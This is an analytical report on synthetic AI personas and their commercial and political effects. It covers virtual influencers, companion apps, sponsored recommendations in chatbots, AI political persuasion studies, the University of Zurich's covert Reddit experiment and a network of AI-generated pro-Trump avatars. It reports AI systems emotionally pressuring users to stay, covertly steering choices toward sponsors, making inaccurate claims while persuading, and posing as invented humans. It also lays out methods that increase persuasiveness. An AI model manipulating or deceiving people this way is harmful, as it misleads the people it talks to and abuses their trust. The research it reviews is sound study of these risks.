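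*Artificial Intelligence in Influencer Marketing* (Looi and Kahlor, 2024) compared 99,680 Instagram posts and also found that human influencers drew more engagement than virtual ones. The Advertising Research Foundation's *Why Virtual Influencers Generate Less Engagement* (2026) summarises eight experiments, published in the Journal of Advertising Research, that may explain this. Participants thought virtual influencers deserved their success less, so they envied them less, engaged less with their posts and responded less well to the brands. A human influencer's holiday photo can sell a suitcase partly because viewers want the holiday, but it is harder to envy a virtual influencer for a trip that never happened. Virtual influencers did better with futuristic or technological products, which seemed to suit them.

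Researchers disagree about whether a character should look human. *How and When Do Virtual Influencers Work?* (2026), which combines 76 studies with 64,545 participants, links human-likeness to stronger purchase intention and finds no significant effect of follower numbers. Chu and colleagues also found that human-like characters produced stronger intentions than anime-like ones. But MediaCat's *Influencer study* reports a randomised experiment by Dominyka Venciute and colleagues in which cartoonish characters did as well as real people and realistic characters did worse.

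Part of the explanation may be that the review of 76 studies defines "human-likeness" to include behaviour and emotion as well as appearance. A cartoon that answers questions warmly could score higher than a photorealistic woman who only poses. The review also relies on correlations, and people who like a character may rate it highly on everything, including how human it seems.

In a study of Instagram characters in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, Lebrecht and colleagues suggest that audiences prefer a coherent and openly virtual identity to ambiguous realism. Visibly computer-made characters were only 9% of the sample but accounted for more than half of the most-viewed videos. Photorealistic characters accounted for nine of the 11 videos with the most likes per follower, which the researchers take as a sign that realism helps engagement. But photorealistic characters were 91% of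 the sample, so they would be expected to account for about ten of the 11 by chance.

The case for coherence is weaker. In the sample, 78% of the characters kept a stable appearance, personality and story. But the study covered only large accounts, so it can't show whether characters that failed were less coherent. It also had no purchase data.

Some of the best evidence on actual sales comes from livestream shopping in China, where viewers buy products while a presenter shows them. UBC News' *AI salespeople aren’t better than humans… yet* (2025) describes a study of 328 products sold by a fashion retailer on Tmall, a large Chinese shopping site. The researchers compared sales before and after the retailer introduced artificial presenters, called "digital streamers". Seventy-two products had a digital streamer, 74 had a human and 182 had no presenter. Human presenters raised sales considerably,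 while digital ones did barely better than no presenter. The retailer presumably chose which products got which presenter, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide.

The same researchers then worked with an online grocer and gradually improved a basic cartoon presenter. Letting it answer viewers' questions in real time raised the number of products sold by 25% and revenue by 86%. If both estimates are right, revenue per item rose by about half, so viewers also bought more expensive products. A more human voice and face helped less, and only answering questions made it perform as well as human presenters.

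This makes an AI-driven persona that talks to its followers look more commercially promising than a character that only poses for pictures. A digital presenter may be worth using even if it sells less per hour, because it can run all day at low cost, as an analyst told China Daily.

### Invented customers

Almost none of this research is very informative about accounts like Ya Lili, whose viewers may believe that the delighted customer exists. In a typical experiment, participants know or can guess that the virtual influencer is artificial, and the researchers measure how much that puts them off. A viewer who thinks an invented customer is real won't be put off in this way and is closer to the participants who saw a human influencer. Any advantage that human influencers have in these experiments could therefore extend to the invented customer.

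In the envy experiments, for example, people engaged less with virtual influencers because they doubted that the characters deserved their success. A viewer who believes the woman with the shower scrubber is real has no such doubt, and probably isn't thinking about success at all, because the woman seems to be an ordinary buyer with no reason to lie.

The finding that influencers outperform brands' own posts is more relevant. It suggests that a seller benefits when an apparent outsider delivers the message, and an owner who invents the outsider may get that benefit without persuading a real person to endorse the product. However, the benefit might be much smaller for an anonymous customer, who lacks an influencer's reputation and following. Ya Lili's billion views measure only attention. Without sales figures and a comparison with similar videos that viewers know are fake, nobody can tell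 how many scrubbers the deception sold.

### Attachment as a sales channel

VTuber companies' financial accounts are evidence of actual large-scale purchases. The table uses Cover's figures from Envalith and Anycolor's from Quartr's *ANYCOLOR (5032) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2025).

| Source of revenue | Cover, year to March 2026 | Anycolor, May to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Merchandise, including digital goods | 48% | 66% |
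| Live events | 19% | 13% |
| Streaming and content | 19% | 9% |
| Licences, advertising tie-ups and other promotion | 15% | 12% |

(Cover's shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Streaming brings in far less than merchandise. Streaming revenue includes memberships, advertising and viewers' paid messages, which get a lot of attention because everyone watching can see them and a performer may read them out on air. Merchandise still accounted for 11.4 billion of Anycolor's 16.6 billion yen in sales in May to July 2026, helped by music CDs, according to Quartr.

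A fan who buys a keychain with a character's face on it knows what it is and roughly who profits, so these sales are not covert persuasion. They do show that attachment to a drawn character can get people to spend money, though some of these fans might otherwise have spent it on a human pop group. The sales don't measure how well the character could sell another company's products. The bottom row shows only what other companies paid, and followers may have spent much more or much less on the products.

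Cover's recent troubles suggest that fans are attached partly to particular performers. In a results briefing published by Logmi Finance, the company blamed weaker streaming and online sales on "changes in talent composition", the mood among fans and American tariffs. It also expected to lose several hundred million yen because one star, Hoshimachi Suisei, was setting up her own office for her music career. Quartr's *COVER Q2 2027 earnings summary* reports that revenue fell by 3.6% in the next half-year, and that growth in licensing, led by a smartphone game, offset declines elsewhere. Because several things changed at once, it is impossible to tell how much each performer was worth, but a company that replaced its performers with language models might lose some customers.

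Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, benefit more directly from users' attachment. They earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so most gain when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what six popular apps do when a user says goodbye. In 1,200 chats, a language model played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges.

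In five of the apps, 37% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies in 200 farewells, so companions evidently don't have to behave this way.

The researchers then tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Participants who got a polite goodbye in return stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. Those whom Jessie told it wanted "to say one more thing" before they went stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Those who got a needier plea, "I exist solely for you", stayed for 42 seconds.

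The paper reports an increase of "up to 14×", but from a starting point of only a quarter of a message. Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra engagement, while enjoyment and guilt did not. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell, 75% of people said again that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely.

Participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, so the experiment mostly measured curiosity and politeness. A user who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might respond much more strongly, or might have learned to ignore it. Participants also gave the app time rather than money. An owner with something to sell would mainly use that extra time to sell it, and the "one more thing" could be a pitch for a product such as face cream. But in a further experiment, these tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app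 and criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

### Advertising inside a conversation

OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), the pilot reportedly reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks. An AI-driven persona could also recommend products in conversation, and researchers have begun to measure how well this works.

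In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Participants expected to receive the book. They did not know that the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books they saw as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading language models.

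| How the researchers promoted the books | Participants who chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and their detection score was the share of those books that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22% of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot, and 15% of those who talked to the secretive one, reported any steering. In another group, a warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book lowered the persuasive chatbot's success rate only to 55.5%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

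Chatting with the model made little difference to which books people chose until the researchers told it to persuade. It then praised sponsored books lavishly, tailored its pitch to the reader, and raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model played down the others more, but this is only a correlation, because the model chose its own tactics. If the effect is real, a persona could sell a cream without overpraising it, by being unenthusiastic about every other cream a follower mentions.

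Choosing a free book is not the same as buying one, so Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar instead of the book they had chosen. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. If people kept sponsored books as often as other books, and about 35% of each group kept theirs, then roughly 21% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot preferred a sponsored book to a dollar (0.612 × 0.35), compared with about 8% of those who used the search page.

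After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade. Most people who had kept their book stood by the choice, so many were apparently content with the book the chatbot had steered them towards. The typical reader lost little, although the sponsor gained a lot. The loss could be far greater with a useless supplement or an expensive loan.

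The experiment probably overstates the effect on ordinary purchases in one respect, because participants had little at stake and no reason to prefer one unfamiliar novel to another. It may understate the effect in other respects, because the sponsored books were random rather than chosen to suit the reader, and participants had no existing relationship with the chatbot.

An earlier experiment also found that people were bad at spotting ads in a chatbot's answers. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 179 people used a chatbot, which in some groups included personalised product mentions in its replies. Participants often noticed the products without thinking of them as advertising. They rated answers with undisclosed ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads. Even when the chatbot disclosed the advertising, 49% noticed no ads.

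Asking for a table may be a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a request of about thirty tokens (roughly twenty words) defeated sponsored recommendations in tests on twelve models. A table presumably makes it harder to praise one product and neglect the rest. But a user has to think of asking for one, which is unlikely while she is telling Petra how much she dreads her sister's wedding.

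None of these chatbots was a character with fans. Research on AI in livestreaming has concentrated on shopping and largely ignored entertainers, according to *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025). Followers may trust a character they love more than they trust a shopping assistant, but they usually come to be entertained rather than to choose a product. It is also unclear whether these methods would change a long-held political belief, which is much harder than influencing which novel someone chooses.

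### A trial with real money

Researchers could settle much of this by randomly changing what real shoppers see and recording what they buy. Large online retailers already run such trials. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes one of AI-generated product descriptions with about 4.8 million consumers and another of AI-generated messages with 13.7 million.

Experiments that measure purchases need many participants because few people buy anything after seeing a post. Suppose 1.0% of viewers buy Petra's cream, and a notice saying "This person is AI-generated" would reduce that to 0.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0.991) ÷ 0.001², or about 148,000 people in each group. An experiment with a few hundred participants would almost certainly fail to detect this 10%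 drop in sales.

A platform could take existing posts by characters it knows to be artificial and, for a few weeks, show a random half of viewers a notice disclosing this. The test should use existing posts because it would be wrong to invent new fake customers just to see how many people they fool. If viewers who saw the notice bought less than those who didn't, the deception had been helping to sell the product. If both groups bought about the same amount, viewers were probably buying because of the price or the video, and the fake identity did less commercial damage than critics fear.

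The trial should also record returns, repeat purchases and each person's total spending on similar products. Researchers could then distinguish customers who switched from one decent cream to another, and lost very little, from those who spent money on an extra cream they didn't need. To measure the effect of attachment, they could have a popular character recommend a product to a random half of its followers, then compare how much the recommendation increased purchases among people who had followed it for a week and people who had followed it for two years. Comparing each group's total purchases could be misleading, because long-standing followers may simply be keener shoppers.

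## Whether synthetic personas change political beliefs

Sales records can't show whether someone has changed their mind about immigration, so researchers who study political persuasion usually ask people how far they agree with a statement, show them something meant to persuade them, and ask again. The best recent studies have tested either chatbots, which have no followers, or human influencers. An AI-driven persona with a large following and a political purpose would have something in common with both.

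### Conversations with chatbots

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults chat with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model that argued for it, and rated it again. Averaged across versions of the experiment, they ended up 9.4 points more favourable to the position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation with a model.

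These points measure average agreement. A ten-point effect could mean that everyone agreed a little more, so it doesn't imply that one person in ten changed sides.

Much of the effect doesn't require a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that reading a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved participants 6.1 points, and talking to the same model moved them 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved participants 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. A persona that never replied could therefore get about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, if people read its posts as attentively as they read a message in a survey. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, so the added effect of conversation may depend on the setting.

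One way an owner can make a model more persuasive is to use a second model to choose its replies. Hackenburg's team trained such a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open-source models achieved without it. A small model that could run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added only about 0.6 points to the big companies' models.

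Models also persuaded more when the researchers told them to concentrate on facts and evidence, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model about the participant's opinions and background added just 0.4 points. That is reassuring about the common fear of personalized persuasion, but the personal details were mostly demographic and political, quite different from what a follower might tell Petra after months of private messages.

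Support for a candidate is harder to shift than support for a policy. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in Nature, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the promoted candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than an average political advertisement achieves. The effect was larger among people who had opposed the candidate, and larger when the model discussed policies instead of personality. The effect reached double digits for a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, perhaps because fewer people had settled opinions about it.

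Lin's team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in all three countries a short chat moved voters toward the candidate they had liked less.

A month later, about a third of the effect remained in Lin's experiment, and between 36% and 42% remained in Hackenburg's.

### Why persuasive chatbots make more false claims

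Hackenburg's team found that the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than any rhetorical technique. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Moral appeals tailored to the listener's values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the other person's experiences, both did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive.

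The models that made more claims were also less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had started out opposed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, roughly 30% of them inaccurate.

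The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers instructed one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Once they controlled for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones had no apparent effect on persuasion. A model probably soon runs out of solid evidence for a position and then makes claims that only sound right. An owner could therefore spread many falsehoods just by telling a persona to "use plenty of facts".

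In Lin's experiments, models that promoted right-leaning candidates made considerably more inaccurate claims than models that promoted left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts.

### AI against human experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with people who persuade others professionally or in competition. They ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people without telling them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The table gives the effects on opinions about ten UK policies.

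| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters, after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without limits | About 13 |

The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

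A persona posing as a human would need limits like these, because no person can type 294 words in a second. Going by this experiment, the limits would make it about four points less persuasive, but it would still be as persuasive as a champion debater and could argue with thousands of people at once.

Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

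The researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A conversation can therefore still have a small effect months later. An owner who only needs people to act on a particular day could avoid most of this decay by having the persona start its conversations that week.

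There is some evidence that AI can get people to act. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. Donating part of an unexpected £1 is also much easier than changing one's vote.

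### The University of Zurich's secret experiment

All these participants knew they were taking part in research. In the Reddit experiment that Linch describes, a University of Zurich group tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were being studied. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the group ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta".

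The accounts didn't disclose that AI wrote their comments, and some claimed identities that none of the people running them had. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) mentions accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The accounts had hardly any pictures or devoted followers, but they otherwise resembled the unlabelled personas that worry people.

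*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), by anonymous researchers, describes how their software randomly assigned each suitable new post one of three kinds of AI reply and drafted 16 versions. Another model chose the best version in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked it for harmful content, and an account posted it after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

Replies based only on the post earned a delta 17% of the time. A second kind also used a model's guesses about the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the author's last 100 posts and comments. These earned deltas 18% of the time, so personalisation again added little or nothing. Replies from a model trained to imitate the forum's past successes earned them 9% of the time. The rate for human users was 3%.

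That comparison with humans is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers randomly assigned the three AI methods but had no randomly assigned human replies. The 3% figure also includes replies that people wrote hastily. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they excluded posts that were later gone from the forum. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, a rate of just under 8%, though its figures probably don't cover the same comments as the researchers' analysis.

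The experiment also can't show whether the invented identities helped, because the researchers didn't randomly vary whether the same argument included a line such as "I'm a trauma counsellor". A delta is a polite public concession from someone who came looking for counterarguments, and nobody checked whether these people still held their new opinions a week later.

The evidence that AI accounts can pass as human is stronger. According to the researchers, no user ever suggested that AI had written the comments. But 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that Reddit's automated spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users.

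The forum's moderators revealed the experiment on 26 April 2025, and the reaction was furious. Users had not agreed to take part, and the researchers knew the forum's rules banned AI-generated comments. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen."

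Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, said the experiment had damaged the forum itself, since people might no longer trust that they were debating other people. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias (2025) also condemned the experiment on behalf of a coalition of technology researchers. The moderators had helped other academics who asked first, so the team had a more honest option, though the moderators might well have refused this request.

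The university's ethics committee had approved the study. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but told the moderators the risks were "minimal" and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the university then promised a detailed investigation and said the researchers had decided not to publish. The best-known test of covert AI personas is therefore available only as a short summary, and its results are difficult to check.

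### Human influencers followed for months

A persona can appear in someone's feed every day, mostly talking about subjects other than politics, but it rarely gets to argue with that person for 15 minutes. The best test of this regular exposure used human influencers. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election and encouraged most of them to start following five new creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube.

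Some participants got progressive creators who talked mainly about politics. Others got creators who mostly made videos on topics such as food or fashion, but also belonged to a programme that paid them to make about ten videos a year on policy issues without endorsing a party. A comparison group got creators who almost never mentioned politics. The experiment ran from August to December.

By the election, participants following either kind of progressive creator held policy views about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those of the comparison group. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is 2.5 points. The gap arose partly because the comparison group became more conservative, possibly from spending more time on platforms where right-leaning content was doing well. In January, participants who had followed progressive creators still favoured liberal causes more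 when choosing where to donate. But the creators did not make them more likely to vote or protest.

The mostly apolitical creators changed participants' policy views about as much as the political creators did, with far less political material. Participants watched roughly 11 to 15 videos by each of their five creators. About 20% of the apolitical creators' videos touched on politics, compared with 77% of the political creators' videos. If participants saw a typical selection, viewers of the apolitical creators watched 11 to 15 political videos in four months, and viewers of the political creators watched 42 to 58.

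Trust may explain the difference. Participants found the mostly apolitical creators more trustworthy and informative, and the creators most influenced the people who felt closest to them. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign closeness, and people may have felt closer to creators whose opinions they already partly shared. A group that received similar arguments by text message and email generally changed less, which fits the trust explanation, but its members also spent much less time on those messages.

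The project had a potential conflict of interest because two of the co-authors came from the programme that paid the creators. Only the academic members of the team collected and analysed the data, and they followed a detailed plan they had registered in advance.

However, *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?* (Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, 2026), cited by Chmel and colleagues, found no change in attitudes in a month-long experiment with college students. Chmel and colleagues also cite a study of Instagram influencers who lost loyal followers when they suddenly became political after the Israel–Hamas conflict began. An owner who turns a popular cookery character into a campaigner overnight could likewise lose the audience that made it worth using. A gradual change would be safer and harder to notice.

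Synthetic characters may also have more difficulty earning this kind of trust. MediaWell's *Like & Subscribe* (2026) attributes the backlash against Meta's AI characters to a feeling that a corporation was trying to manufacture lived experience, which audiences value highly. An owner who passes a character off as human avoids this problem as long as nobody finds out.

### From a paid conversation to a feed

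Simon's objection that researchers paid people to chat with AI also applies to Chmel's influencer experiment. Its main results come from participants who were offered $20 every two weeks for passing a quiz about their creators' videos. The Reddit users weren't paid, but they had asked for an argument. Someone who sees Petra while scrolling on the bus is not being paid and hasn't asked for an argument, and may look for only two seconds.

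Lin's laboratory participants also knew that an AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and could be on guard. A persona's followers might not suspect that it is an AI or that it is trying to persuade them. But hiding the AI may not help an owner much when the argument rests on facts. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was persuasive whether the researchers presented it as an expert, an ordinary person or an AI. Concealment probably matters more when a persona relies on experience it never had, for example by claiming that a local hospital turned it away.

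The number of people who will talk to a persona is a much bigger constraint. Suppose 1% of the people who see its posts have a long political conversation with it. If each conversation moves someone by 10 points, the average effect across everyone reached is 0.01 × 10, or 0.1 points. If about a seventh of that lasts for several months, as in the 2026 follow-up, the average falls to around 0.014 points. Better arguments can't raise this average much. Training a model for persuasion increased its effect by half at most, whereas a post that spreads widely can multiply the audience by a hundred.

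An average can hide a concentrated effect. The 10,000 people who talk to the persona might all live in one closely fought constituency, and an owner with good data could try to arrange that.

A stronger reply is that the other 990,000 people still see the posts. If 4% of everyone reached watched the persona as faithfully as Chmel's participants watched their creators, and moved by the same 2.5 points, that would add another 0.04 × 2.5, or 0.1 points, as much as all the conversations combined. Watching a likeable character for a few minutes a week takes less effort than debating one, so 4% seems at least as plausible as 1%. People who choose a character may also become more attached to it than people who follow one to earn money from quizzes. Chmel and colleagues suspect that their results understate creators' influence for this reason.

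The two routes could also reinforce each other. A persona that chats with the same follower every night could keep renewing an effect that would otherwise fade. But Hackenburg's team tested only separate conversations between strangers, and named repeated conversation as a question for future research. Repetition might equally become tiresome, and may not make a persona's views more convincing.

The effect of apparent agreement among many speakers is even harder to judge from these studies, because the chatbot experiments used one persuader at a time. But Chmel's participants followed five creators who leaned the same way, so some of that experiment's effect may have come from hearing similar opinions from several people. If so, a single persona would persuade less than the experiment suggests, and a group of personas, such as the pro-Trump avatars of 2026, might persuade more than any one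 of them could alone.

### A trial in the feed itself

To settle the question, researchers would need to put synthetic personas in people's ordinary feeds for about six months without paying anyone to watch. Participants would agree beforehand that some accounts they saw might be artificial and might have a hidden purpose, and would learn which ones at the end. Knowing this would make them somewhat warier than real followers, but getting their consent would avoid repeating what happened on Reddit. The personas should make only true claims, on an issue where a changed opinion would do little harm.

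One group would see a character that posts about cooking and never mentions politics. For a second group, the same character would support rent control in one post out of ten. A third group would see those posts and could also chat with the character. A fourth would see as many political posts as the second, but from five characters who seemed not to know one another, so any difference between those two groups would come from apparent agreement rather than repetition. An apparently unrelated survey would measure everyone's opinions before the trial, at the end and six months later. The analysis would have to include people who scrolled past every post, since they make up most of a real audience.

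The trial would need to be large. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the usual 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two groups requires 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 1², or 9,800 people in each. If people's ratings before and after have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ratings cuts this to about 3,500. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points would take a hundred times as many people, around 350,000 per group, and only a platform could run a trial that large.

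If the cooking character alone shifted opinions by a point or more, and the shift lasted six months, the sceptics' argument that attention is scarce would be much weaker, because the character would have persuaded people with the attention they normally give. If only the group that could chat changed its mind, the danger would depend mainly on how many followers start a conversation. If five characters did much better than one with the same number of posts, investigators would have good reason to worry less about any single persona's popularity and more about who was running several together.

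## When a network of personas is an influence operation

Investigators usually see a group of personas long before they learn who runs it, so they have to judge it from its posts. They ask whether the accounts deceive people about who is speaking. Deception alone does not make the group an influence operation, so they also ask whether the accounts act together, whether their aim is political, and whether anyone can identify a sponsor.

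### The tests

*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, sorts the evidence about influence operations into actor, behaviour and content. It notes that other researchers want to add distribution, meaning how the material reaches people.

Coordinated accounts share scripts, images and characters, but such sharing alone is weak evidence of coordination because people on social media copy each other all the time. Deception about identity is easier to establish when the speaker is a photorealistic person who doesn't exist and the account doesn't disclose this. A political aim is much harder to prove, since the same post can help a party win votes or a trader sell red caps.

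The forty invented townspeople who complain about a wind farm are an influence operation from the day they start posting, even if nobody ever finds out who paid for them. Identifying the sponsor still matters because it often reveals the aim. An invoice from a rival energy company, for example, would suggest a commercial motive.

Investigators measure reach separately, often with the Breakout Scale, which has six levels. Category One is activity on a single platform that doesn't spread further. Category Three involves several platforms and some signs that real audiences have picked up the material. The scale measures how far a message travelled and can't show whether anyone believed it.

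### The 304 pro-Trump avatars

In one TikTok video, a blonde woman at a racetrack says that anyone who supports Trump has just made a friend. A brunette says the same thing at a stadium, and a redhead says it at a basketball court. The three videos have identical captions, and all three women are AI-generated. The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the Times began tracking such videos in January 2026 and found at least 304 TikTok accounts sharing them. Researchers at Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL) found another dozen accounts on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and an analyst at the security company Alethea found nine on YouTube.

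The accounts deceived people about who was speaking. None of the accounts the Times reviewed disclosed that AI had made the videos, and most claimed to be from American states, though their captions praised the "presidont" in stilted English. One avatar had a heavy foreign accent in its first two posts on 15 January and an American accent the next day. The comments suggested that many viewers thought the avatars were real people.

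The evidence of coordination is good but not conclusive. The same characters, including a woman in a wheelchair and a blonde in braids on a farm, appeared on several accounts. At least 13 biographies contained the same garbled sentence, and several accounts followed one another. Unconnected spammers might produce some of these patterns by copying whatever was popular or buying the same templates. The Times described several clusters of linked accounts, a more cautious claim than that one person ran all 304.

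It is much less clear whether the aim was political. The videos praised Trump and discussed abortion and the war in Iran, but many also asked viewers to follow the account. The Star's *Fervent and fake*, an AFP report, quotes an avatar promising to follow anyone who comments that they voted for Trump. A campaign would more likely ask them to vote again. One pro-Trump avatar on Instagram linked to a shop selling MAGA-themed artwork for up to $500. Daniel Schiff, GRAIL's co-director, told AFP that many such accounts were "using politics as a means rather than an end".

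The Times and the researchers it consulted found no similar left-leaning network. This is weak evidence of a political sponsor, because a trader with no political opinions would also pick the audience that responded best.

Nobody has identified a sponsor. The Republican National Committee said it was not involved. TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts, found "zero indication of covert influence operations" and concluded that they were run by spammers seeking engagement. It said it was removing the accounts.

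TikTok's conclusion deserves some weight, because a platform has records of its accounts that journalists don't. But its statement gave the public no evidence to check, and TikTok had an obvious reason to prefer "spam" to "influence operation" in an election year. The accounts could also be both, if a company ran them purely for money and the money came from a client with a political purpose.

The cost does little to narrow down who might run the network. Zuhair Lakhani, who co-founded a company that makes AI influencers, estimated that each post cost $1 to $3 to generate. The Times followed one account that posted 37 videos. If all 304 accounts had posted that many, the 11,248 videos would have cost about $11,000 to $34,000. A government could afford that, but so could a moderately successful T-shirt seller. The average account would have to earn only $37 to $111 to cover its videos.

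### Why researchers were still worried

Several accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than 500,000 views, although bots may have inflated the figures. Trump reposted a video from one of the accounts, in which a platinum-blonde avatar made unfounded claims about California's governor. That account had more than 51,000 TikTok followers, but Trump's repost could reach a far larger audience.

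Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that teaches people about AI, thought the accounts were meant to create "an illusion of a consensus". They could create that illusion whether their owner wanted votes or advertising money, so TikTok's finding about motive doesn't remove the concern.

Researchers also suspected that somebody was experimenting with the avatars' appearance. One account's avatar changed six times across 37 videos, with different hair and eye colours. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, GRAIL's other co-director, said some accounts might be making such small changes to appeal to particular audiences. The changes could equally come from careless use of an image generator. If they were deliberate tests, the owner was learning which faces conservative viewers respond to, and could use that knowledge later or sell it.

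An account can also keep its audience when its purpose changes. In October 2026 Graphika flagged an account with more than 200,000 followers that presented itself as a Philippine culture blog but had begun posting pro-China material and divisive posts about the United States. According to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), Graphika couldn't tell whether somebody had hijacked the account or its operator had sold it or lost control of it some other way. A spammer's pro-Trump avatar with 50,000 followers could also change hands without any change to the face its followers see.

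### What the midterms revealed

The Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November. That makes a very large effect from the avatars hard to believe, but it doesn't rule out a small one, because nobody knows what the result would have been without them. By early December, nobody appeared to have publicly identified the accounts' owner or published a measurement of the accounts' effect on voters.

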